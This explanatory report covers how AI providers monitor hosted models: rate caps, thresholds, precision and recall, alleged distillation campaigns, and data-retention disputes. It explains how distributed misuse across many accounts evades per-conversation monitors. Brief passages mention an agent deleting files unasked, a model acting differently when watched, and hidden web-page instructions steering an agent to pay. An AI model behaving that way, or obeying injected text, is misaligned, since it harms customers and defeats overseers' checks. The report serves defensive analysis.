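# Aggregate monitoring, rate limits and statistical thresholds in deployed AI systems

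## What aggregate monitoring, rate limits and thresholds are

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run large AI models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. A *provider* is any company that runs a model and serves it to customers, whether it developed the model or hosts it for the developer. Every request passes through the provider's servers, which lets the provider limit harm after a model is released. Providers cap how much each customer can use. They also analyze many conversations or accounts together to find patterns that no single one shows, which is called *aggregate monitoring*, and they act when a count or score passes a set value.

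A case from February 2026 shows why a provider would monitor requests in aggregate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that told the company's model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with full reasoning. Many office workers send similar prompts, but variants of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic concluded that the senders were collecting Claude's answers to train rival models, a practice called distillation. It blamed three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

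That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a working programmer. Usage varied widely, though, and Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least several thousand each. The counts and the attribution come from an Anthropic post that also argues for chip export controls, which the company supports. The totals therefore warrant some caution, but the basic problem doesn't depend on them.

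Attackers can do the same with a cyberattack. *Distributed misuse* means splitting a harmful task across several conversations or accounts so that each part looks harmless. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in a test environment and tested it against a monitor that scored one conversation at a time. At settings that flagged few harmless conversations, the monitor caught essentially every attack within a single conversation and about 20% of the distributed ones.

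### The path of a request

One of those data-analyst prompts would pass through several steps in a provider's service. Providers arrange the steps differently, but the published descriptions agree on most of them.

The provider first works out who sent the request. Each customer has an account, a means of payment and a key that goes with every request. Often the customer is a business with thousands of users behind one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that such businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled form of the user's name or email address, which lets OpenAI trace activity to one person without learning who that person is. The provider also checks the account against its *rate limit*, a cap on requests, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or spending per unit of time. The data-analyst prompt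 is well within this limit.

The next step is a *single-conversation monitor*, a classifier or model that scores one conversation at a time for harm. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, a page about Azure OpenAI Service, describes classifiers that sort harmful text into categories and assign each a severity. A request for business analysis gets the lowest score, and the model's answer also passes a similar check.

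When the request comes from an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps), one message from a user can set off a loop of calls. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the workflow of such an application into eight stages, several of which can repeat. If the application runs on the customer's machines, the provider receives only the text that reaches the model and may never learn what the tools did with the model's answer.

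The provider then logs the exchange, unless it has a contract with the customer to keep nothing. The prompt starts to look strange only at this point. Microsoft's system scores customers' usage patterns, taking account of how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. A *cross-account monitor* also keeps evidence from earlier conversations, including other users', and uses it to assess new requests. Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic, none of which is visible in any single prompt.

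In the last stage, the provider may act. Microsoft employees may review what the automated stages flagged, according to *Azure Open AI content filtering*; elsewhere the account may get a warning, an error message or a ban. By then the provider may have answered many requests. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, yet the campaign came to more than 13 million exchanges.

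### Caps, monitors and thresholds

Three different controls are at work along that path, and people often run them together.

A cap applies to every customer in the same tier, whatever they write. It needs no judgement about content, so it is easy to run and predictable. But a heavy honest user hits the cap, while a patient attacker with many accounts stays under it. Anthropic reports that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing the ones Anthropic banned.

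A monitor produces a score, a count or a group of similar conversations, but this output alone changes nothing for the customer.

A *threshold* is the value of a score or count at which a set action follows. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an example. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. The rule combines a level of risk, a number of repeats and a length of time, and OpenAI could loosen or tighten any of these without changing the classifier that sorts the requests.

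How narrowly a provider can target an action depends on the identity step. When suspicious cybersecurity traffic exceeds "defined thresholds", OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access from a single end user if the customer supplies safety identifiers. Without them, the whole organisation may lose access.

The word "threshold" has a second meaning in AI policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the written safety policies of twelve AI companies, nine of which set *capability* thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company must strengthen its protections. Companies test for them mostly before release, whereas the thresholds in a monitoring system apply to the traffic it observes. A model that crosses a capability threshold may need stricter monitoring before the company can release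 it.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Any threshold lets some harm through and stops some harmless use. Four numbers measure how much, and a table of invented counts shows how they relate. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Brown and colleagues used a similar ratio in the more dilute of their two simulated mixtures, sampling 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. The harmful share of real traffic is probably smaller.

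| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful before any flagging: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
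- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

Although the monitor wrongly flags only 2% of harmless conversations, seven in ten of the conversations it flags are harmless, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. Precision falls further as harm gets rarer. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed cases but add to the 198 false alarms.

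A provider cannot fill in the whole table for live traffic. It can measure the monitor's precision by reviewing the 278 flagged conversations. To measure recall, it would also need to know how many of the 9,722 conversations the monitor passed were harmful, and no one has reviewed those. Recall figures therefore usually come from tests in which researchers planted the harmful cases.

Brown and colleagues count an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. A monitor can therefore have high recall and still let most of each attack through, so they also report *time to detection*, the number of harmful steps that happen before the monitor flags one. The score is zero if the monitor flags the first harmful step.

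### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

Providers also watch for harm that comes from the model itself rather than from a person using it. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes acceptable use policies, which set rules for users, from model behaviour policies, which set rules for what the model may do. The company policies that METR compares make a similar split. xAI's covers "malicious use" and "loss of control", and Google DeepMind's has separate categories for misuse and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

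Providers can use the same logs to detect customer misuse and model faults, but the remedies differ. If a coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete in one session out of fifty thousand, no customer has broken a rule, and closing accounts wouldn't help because every customer is using the same model. The provider needs to measure how often the fault occurs, then change, restrict or withdraw the model. With misuse, the average rate matters less than finding the people responsible, who may respond by opening new accounts. A capable model with a fault might also behave differently if it could tell when someone was checking.

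Some cases fit neither description well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a web page on which a stranger has hidden instructions to make a payment. A third party manipulated the model and the customer did nothing wrong, but a rule that suspends any account linked to suspicious payments would still punish the customer.

### Where the approach came from

Most of these methods did not begin with AI. Email services limited how quickly senders could send messages, and card companies scored transactions, long before anyone sold access to a language model. Klyman notes that acceptable use policies were already common on public computers, websites and social media. AI companies adopted these policies along with their penalties, which include bans and limits on the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues point to another precedent, the security teams that monitor a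 company's computers for signs of intrusion and respond to what they find.

Work on AI added an argument about how to release a dangerous technology. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer who publishes the file gives up control of the tool. Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which the developer keeps the file and lets people use the tool through an interface. The developer can then set rules for use, monitor whether customers follow them, block those who don't, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through such an interface.

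Shevlane's list of controls included query quotas, partly to stop customers from copying a model by training on its outputs. Four years later, the distillation campaigns attempted this kind of copying through thousands of accounts. A per-user quota limits such copying only to the extent that the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same user.

He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He answered that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, and that the way to share that power is to put the companies' decisions under regulators or independent bodies. This answer is reasonable only if such oversight exists. Klyman reports that when Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023, only three disclosed how they enforced their use policies, and only two gave users any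 justification when they enforced them.

For the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023, seven AI companies briefly described to governments their policies on monitoring misuse. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* is a single paragraph, but it covers most of the modern system. The company tracks violations by user and customer, triggers automated actions and reviews "based on rules and thresholds", sends difficult cases to human reviewers and audits its classifiers. The paragraph gives no numbers for the thresholds.

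### The limit that open weights set

These controls apply only to models that a provider hosts. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its own service, but customers who object can download the model and run it elsewhere. AISI also lists the public benefits of open weights: private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, a stable base that no company can withdraw, and safety research that needs the weights.

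How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

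The lag is somewhat longer for hacking ability. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

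On any of these figures, monitoring a hosted model delays misuse of a given capability by months but does not prevent it permanently. The price of running open-weight models won't add much to the delay. A long simulated attack that cost AISI about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. The delay helps little unless defenders use it to repair their systems. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can make these repairs before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards.

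The limit applies much less to a model's own misbehaviour. If a provider's model deletes customers' files, the provider has to find out and fix it, regardless of which models other people run on their own computers.

Distillation may shorten the lag. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so any ability they extract from a hosted model can end up in a model that nobody monitors. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it does not estimate how many months this has saved them.

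## Capping how fast and how much each customer can use

The simplest control over a hosted model is a cap on how much each customer can use it. To enforce a cap, the provider must count each customer's usage, and how it counts determines how large a burst of requests a customer can send before the provider starts refusing them.

### Three ways of counting

One common design is the *token bucket*, where a token is a permit to send one request, not a word fragment that a model reads. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most B permits. A request uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate r. Any that arrive when the bucket is full are discarded. When the bucket is empty, the provider rejects requests with an error until a new permit arrives.

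A customer can send at most B + rT requests in a period of length T, because a customer who has been idle starts with B permits and at most rT more arrive during the period. With B = 10 and r = 1 per second, the maximum is 10 + 60 = 70 requests in a minute. Over an hour it is 3,610, only 10 more than the refill alone would allow, so r controls sustained use while B controls bursts.

A fixed window is a cruder method, in which the provider restarts its count at set times, such as the start of each minute, and refuses any request beyond the limit. If the limit is 60 a minute, a customer can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, which is 120 in two seconds. A sliding window prevents this because the provider always counts the requests from the past 60 seconds. The customer can never exceed 60 in any 60-second period, but the provider has to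 store the time of each recent request.

Providers use all three. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company uses a token bucket and warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so a short burst could fail even if the customer sends far fewer than 60 in the whole minute. Google uses a fixed window for its daily request quota, which resets at midnight Pacific time, and a sliding window for spending, which it checks over a rolling ten minutes.

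OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic may grow. According to its *Rate limits*, a customer whose traffic rises too quickly can get an error even while under every per-minute cap. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached 1 million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, reaching 10 million takes about an hour and a half. Failed requests also count toward the per-minute limit, so repeatedly resending a refused request makes the wait longer.

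### What providers cap, and for whom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each cap several quantities at once, and whichever limit a customer reaches first applies. OpenAI counts requests and tokens per minute and per day, images per minute, and minutes of audio for some models. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately. Google also limits each customer to 100 batch jobs (large sets of requests that can wait for an answer) running at the same time.

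All three limit spending as well, and sort customers into *usage tiers*, whose limits rise as a customer spends more or builds up a history. These are the spending caps that they published in the second half of 2026:

| Provider | Tier | How a customer qualifies | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Allowed location | $100 a month |
| OpenAI | Tier 1 | $5 paid | $100 a month |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | $50 paid | $500 a month |
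| OpenAI | Tier 3 | $100 paid | $1,000 a month |
| OpenAI | Tier 4 | $250 paid | $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI | Tier 5 | $1,000 paid | $200,000 a month |
| Anthropic | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 a month |
| Anthropic | Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic | Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 a month |
| Google | Tier 1 | Linked billing account | $250 |
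| Google | Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 |
| Google | Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Spending limits rise steeply from tier to tier. An OpenAI customer who has paid $250 in total may spend $5,000 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 may spend $200,000. OpenAI's table lists no waiting time, but Google's top tier requires a wait of 30 days. Waiting barely inconveniences most honest companies, and it gives cardholders time to notice that someone has used their stolen card. Anthropic gets a similar effect by starting some new customers in an "Evaluation" tier with limits below the standard ones, which it says helps prevent fraud and abuse.

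Speed limits also differ by model. Anthropic's three standard tiers allow 4,000 to 13,000 requests and 2 million to 10 million input tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 share a lower limit of 500,000 to 4 million input tokens a minute. Text that the servers have already processed and stored in a cache doesn't count toward the limit, so in Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens can process 10 million a minute if 80% of them come from the cache. This limit follows the load on Anthropic's servers, so a cap meant to restrict how much material an agent can work through would have to count cached text too.

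OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and for the projects within it, Anthropic for each organisation, and Google for each project. Creating more keys under one project therefore doesn't increase a customer's total allowance, but opening more organisations does, unless the provider links them.

When a business has thousands of users, the provider's cap covers all of them together, so one abusive user can stay well under it. OpenAI advises these businesses to set a daily, weekly or monthly cap for each user, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it. Google's *Rate limits and quotas* mentions a per-user limit that developers can set in Firebase AI Logic, a Google tool for connecting apps to its Gemini models. In both cases the business decides whether to limit its users, and it may not want to slow them down.

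Subscriptions to chat and coding tools instead cap each person's use. Anthropic's Max plan has a limit for every five hours, a weekly limit across all models and a separate weekly limit for Fable.

### Why providers set caps

OpenAI says its rate limits prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers. By abuse it means flooding the service to disrupt it, which is a problem even when the requests themselves are harmless. Google gives similar reasons and adds that its spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges. Anthropic mentions misuse and capacity first, then overspending and fair distribution. OpenAI comes closest to addressing harmful use in its advice to businesses, where it recommends per-user caps against "automated and high-volume misuse".

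In 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions, starting on 28 August, on top of the existing five-hour limits. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that the company blamed account sharing, resale of access and people who ran Claude around the clock, and expected the limits to affect 5% of users. Anthropic told most subscribers to its largest plan to expect 240 to 480 hours of its Sonnet 4 model a week. A week has 168 hours, so this was enough to keep between one and three sessions running without a break.

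Cost was also a reason for the weekly cap. Anthropic said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", according to Futurism's *Claude Code Red*. A weekly cap is a decent way to limit both such heavy use and resale. Ten people who share one account will use up its allowance about ten times as fast, and the provider can enforce the cap without reading what they write. Many developers nevertheless complained that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the conduct of a few.

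After that the limits moved with the supply of computing power:

- In March 2026 Anthropic made five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* reproduces its estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Users learned of the change from an engineer's post on X, as TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* notes.
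- In May the company reversed that change and doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits new computing capacity. A temporary 50% rise in the tool's weekly limits followed on 13 May, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).
- In July it restricted Fable 5 to half of the normal limits on two of its plans. It admitted that demand for the model had been hard to manage, The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports.
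- In September a permanent rise of 25% replaced the temporary 50%. Users ended up with more than they had in the spring and about 17% less than the week before. Anthropic chose this level after working out how much capacity it could sustain, writes Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*.

At the end of October, Anthropic lifted the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but kept the weekly limit. Verification is automatic and draws on account and payment history, according to *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Newer accounts may keep the five-hour limit until they are verified. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) gives fraud and abuse as the company's reason. The five-hour limit thus restricts how much damage an unverified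 customer can do in an afternoon.

Competition probably played a part too. OpenAI had doubled the allowances on several paid plans a day earlier, and *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, links the two changes.

Providers have changed these limits mostly because of demand, cost, resale, fraud and competition, which makes the limits a poor foundation for a safety measure. If a provider relied on such a cap to limit misuse, the safeguard would weaken whenever the provider raised the cap because a new data centre had opened or a rival had offered higher limits.

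The frequent changes have also led to a lawsuit, described in ChannelNews' *Anthropic Faces Class Action Over Claude Max Usage Limits*. Subscribers argue that the multipliers in the names of the old plans, "5x" and "20x", suggested total usage and not only usage per session. Users circulated a calculation that put the 20x plan's weekly allowance at about 1.7 times that of the 5x plan in some circumstances, for twice the price.

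### Deriving a cap from normal traffic

A provider that wants its cap to separate abuse from ordinary use can start by measuring ordinary use. *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes a tool that Cloudflare, a web security company, sells for doing this on any kind of online service. The tool divides the past seven days into ten-minute periods and counts the requests each session made in each period. It counts each operation separately, since people log in far more often than they reset a password. It then uses these counts to calculate the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and one recommended limit.

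Everyone in a large office may share one internet address, so a limit per address would treat the whole office as one very active user. Counting by session avoids this common mistake.

A limit at the 99th percentile of usage per period interrupts up to one period in a hundred, even if nobody is abusing the service. If each period were an independent draw, a user active in 50 periods a week would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of exceeding the limit at least once that week. In practice, the busiest periods belong mostly to the same heavy users, so fewer people would hit the limit, but they would hit it repeatedly. Cloudflare warns that choosing a single percentile may cause false positives. When it has little confidence in a recommendation, it advises customers to log violations for a while before they block anything.

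When AI providers base limits on measured traffic, they also count any abuse already under way, so a limit that updates automatically every week can drift upward as abuse slowly grows. Normal use is also changing fast, and a cap fitted to people typing in a chat window would probably stop a legitimate coding agent within minutes.

Anthropic's estimates that its changes would affect 5% or 7% of users suggest it does a calculation of this kind. Such a percentage shows how many people a cap will inconvenience, but not how many of them were doing harm.

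### How a cap changes the odds of repeated attempts

Models refuse many harmful requests, but a person may rephrase a refused request and try again. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

However, a rate limit alone only delays an attacker. With a cap of 100 attempts a day, an attacker can make 1,000 attempts in ten days and is back to a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep the risk down, the provider has to limit the total number of attempts, for instance by closing the account.

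Suppose a monitor flags half of all attempts and the provider closes an account at the third flag. The attacker gets six attempts on average (three divided by one half), and the chance of success falls to about 0.6%. But if the attacker has 100 accounts that the provider cannot link, they get about 600 attempts in total, and the chance of success returns to 45%.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
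|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 1,000 | 63% |
| Cap on total attempts | 100 | 9.5% |
| Closure at third flag, one account | about 6 | about 0.6% |
| Closure at third flag, 100 unlinked accounts | about 600 | about 45% |

Closing accounts is therefore much more effective than slowing them down, but most of the benefit disappears if new accounts are cheap. OpenAI's Tier 1 requires a $5 payment, so a hundred accounts would cost $500, plus the trouble of making them look unrelated. This is why caps depend on identity checks and methods for linking accounts.

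All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real attempts are not. An attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, so a cap allows only the least dangerous attempts and helps more than the table suggests. A cap can also help less than the table suggests. If one attacker in a thousand has a method that always works and the others have methods that never do, the average chance of success per attempt is still 0.1%, but no cap makes any difference because the attacker with the working method succeeds on the first attempt.

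The calculation also assumes that the monitor flags successful and failed attempts equally often. If the monitor usually misses successful attempts, an attacker may be flagged for the failed ones and still get one answer unnoticed.

The rule also affects honest users. With a false-positive rate of 2% per conversation, as in the earlier invented example, a harmless user would get a third flag after 150 conversations on average, or about two weeks at ten conversations a day. A provider that counts flags therefore needs either a far more accurate monitor or a rule that lets old flags expire.

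### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 are the best-documented case of customers spreading their use over many accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for most of the three companies' 16 million exchanges, while DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, or less than 1%.

DeepSeek prompted Claude for step-by-step reasoning and had it grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces the scores needed to train another model by trial and error. In some prompts, it asked how to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass censorship. Moonshot wanted examples of coding, data analysis, image interpretation and agents at work, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax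 redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Spending caps like these could have done little to limit this volume of use. If each exchange had cost one cent (an invented price), the average account, with roughly 670 exchanges, would have spent less than $7. All 16 million exchanges would have cost $160,000, which is less than a single customer in Anthropic's present Scale tier is allowed to spend in one month. The accounts in February used several kinds of access and may have had other limits, but the comparison still shows the rough scale.

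The companies had a different reason to avoid a single large account. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and a large customer attracts scrutiny. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access through resellers who controlled many accounts.

Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. The signals it lists are repetition, coordinated timing and content that matched what is most valuable for training a model. It identified the companies behind the accounts from internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It says the technical data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans.

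To counter distillation, Anthropic built classifiers that detect its patterns and tools that look for coordination across accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, but it does not list lower rate limits among its countermeasures.

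*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the public reaction as "notably skeptical". Commentators recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk for training, and that it faced a separate case over data from Reddit. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

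Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also acknowledges that the resellers' traffic included requests from unrelated customers. People in China who merely wanted to use Claude presumably went through the same resellers, and some of the 16 million exchanges may be theirs if Anthropic did not fully separate their requests from those of the three companies. Lichtenberg quotes no reply from the companies and notes that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against them.

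### What caps miss

Usage caps don't catch slow misuse. Someone who asks for one step of a harmful plan each day makes as few requests as the lightest users, so a limit low enough to stop that person would also stop thousands of ordinary customers.

A thief who steals a company's key also gets its tier, including the higher limits the company earned through months of good conduct. The more a provider ties its caps to trust, the more an established key is worth to a criminal. Spending limits reduce the owner's loss but don't prevent it. Google's cap of $200 per ten minutes for its higher tiers would still allow $28,800 in a day. OpenAI's limit on growth could slow a thief who tried to use a large customer's key at full speed, but not one who kept to a small share of the customer's traffic.

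Caps are weakest against harms that take only a single response, such as a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image generation by Grok, the model of its sister company xAI, to paying users, in effect setting everyone else's cap to zero. Such a restriction reduces the number of people who can make harmful images. It also links those who still can to a payment record, which may deter some of them and helps investigators afterwards. But the model can still make the images, and a subscriber who wants one needs only one request, so no limit loose enough for paying customers will stop it.

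## Deciding what to record and who may read it

A provider can enforce a rate limit by keeping a running count of requests, without saving their text. Detecting a pattern across conversations requires keeping some information about what they contained. Suppose a customer asks a harmless question on Tuesday and another on Friday, and together they amount to preparation for an attack. The provider's software can detect this on Friday only if it still has Tuesday's text or something derived from it. Many business customers, however, had negotiated *zero data retention*, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering, apart from stated legal exceptions.

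A provider that keeps records can save the content of conversations or only *metadata*, such as times, token counts and classifier scores. It can keep the records for a day or for years, on its own servers or the customer's, and either party can hold the encryption keys. The provider also decides whether its staff can read the records or only software can.

Metadata is the least intrusive kind of record. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention, so it can count how often a customer's requests trigger them. These counts help detect someone whose individual requests look harmful, but they are much less useful against distributed misuse. The single-conversation monitor that Brown and colleagues tested missed most of that misuse, so a history of its scores would probably have shown little. Stored text also lets investigators search for earlier cases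 when they learn of a new kind of attack, whereas an old score reflects only what the classifier was designed to detect when it ran.

Storing text creates its own risks, because thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it and courts can demand it. A copyright lawsuit involving the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong. Storing less text reduces how much a provider can be forced to hand over.

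### The standard terms

By default, OpenAI logs prompts, responses and classifier results from its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Customers can apply for stricter terms, and OpenAI reserves the right to move some of them back to looser ones:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps for abuse monitoring | Human review by OpenAI |
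|---|---|---|
| Default | Content and metadata, up to 30 days | Not excluded |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No content in the logs, though some features still store it | No logged content to review |
| Zero Data Retention | No content, and stricter settings on some features | No logged content to review |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | No content; the customer stores it | None |
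| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Yes |

After giving written notice, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention and impose Safety Retention or Private Retention on a customer who had zero data retention. It can impose Safety Retention only if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but it states no such condition for Private Retention.

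Anthropic's ordinary retention period is also 30 days. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within that time unless it needs them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which says that by default the company retains no conversation content except for the most capable models. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it.

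Microsoft employees may review flagged prompts on the company's Azure OpenAI Service. If Microsoft approves a customer for zero data retention, it stops both logging that customer's prompts and having people review them, according to *enable zero data retention*, an answer on Microsoft's support forum. This doesn't affect logs that the customer's own application writes. Google offers zero data retention for its Gemini models through its Vertex AI cloud service but not through AI Studio, according to Concentrate AI, a vendor that routes requests to several providers.

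Zero data retention doesn't cover everything a customer sends. A customer with this arrangement at Anthropic can still upload files or run batch jobs, and Anthropic stores both. Nothing blocks these requests or warns the customer that the arrangement doesn't cover them. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US law requires providers to report, is another exception. OpenAI scans images when a customer submits them and keeps suspected CSAM for manual review, even under zero data retention.

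### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with additional safeguards. The change also applied to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the change overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out. Companies that refused could keep using older Claude models.

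Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as repeated attempts to get past a refusal, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open those that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic promised to delete everything else after 30 days.

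Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular with customers and wrote in a report that it would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Some customers supported it. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company.

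If Anthropic stored their data, banks, hospitals and law firms had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow access by an Anthropic reviewer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concludes that these customers accepted review but objected to Anthropic doing it.

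On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions recent deployments that forced customers to let their provider store sensitive content, but doesn't name Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two companies directly.

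Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system (EFS), announced on 1 September, that stores the data in the customer's cloud account. More than 100 customers helped design it, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. As Help Net Security notes, these were large buyers that had chosen to take part, so their approval is weak evidence that smaller firms would approve.

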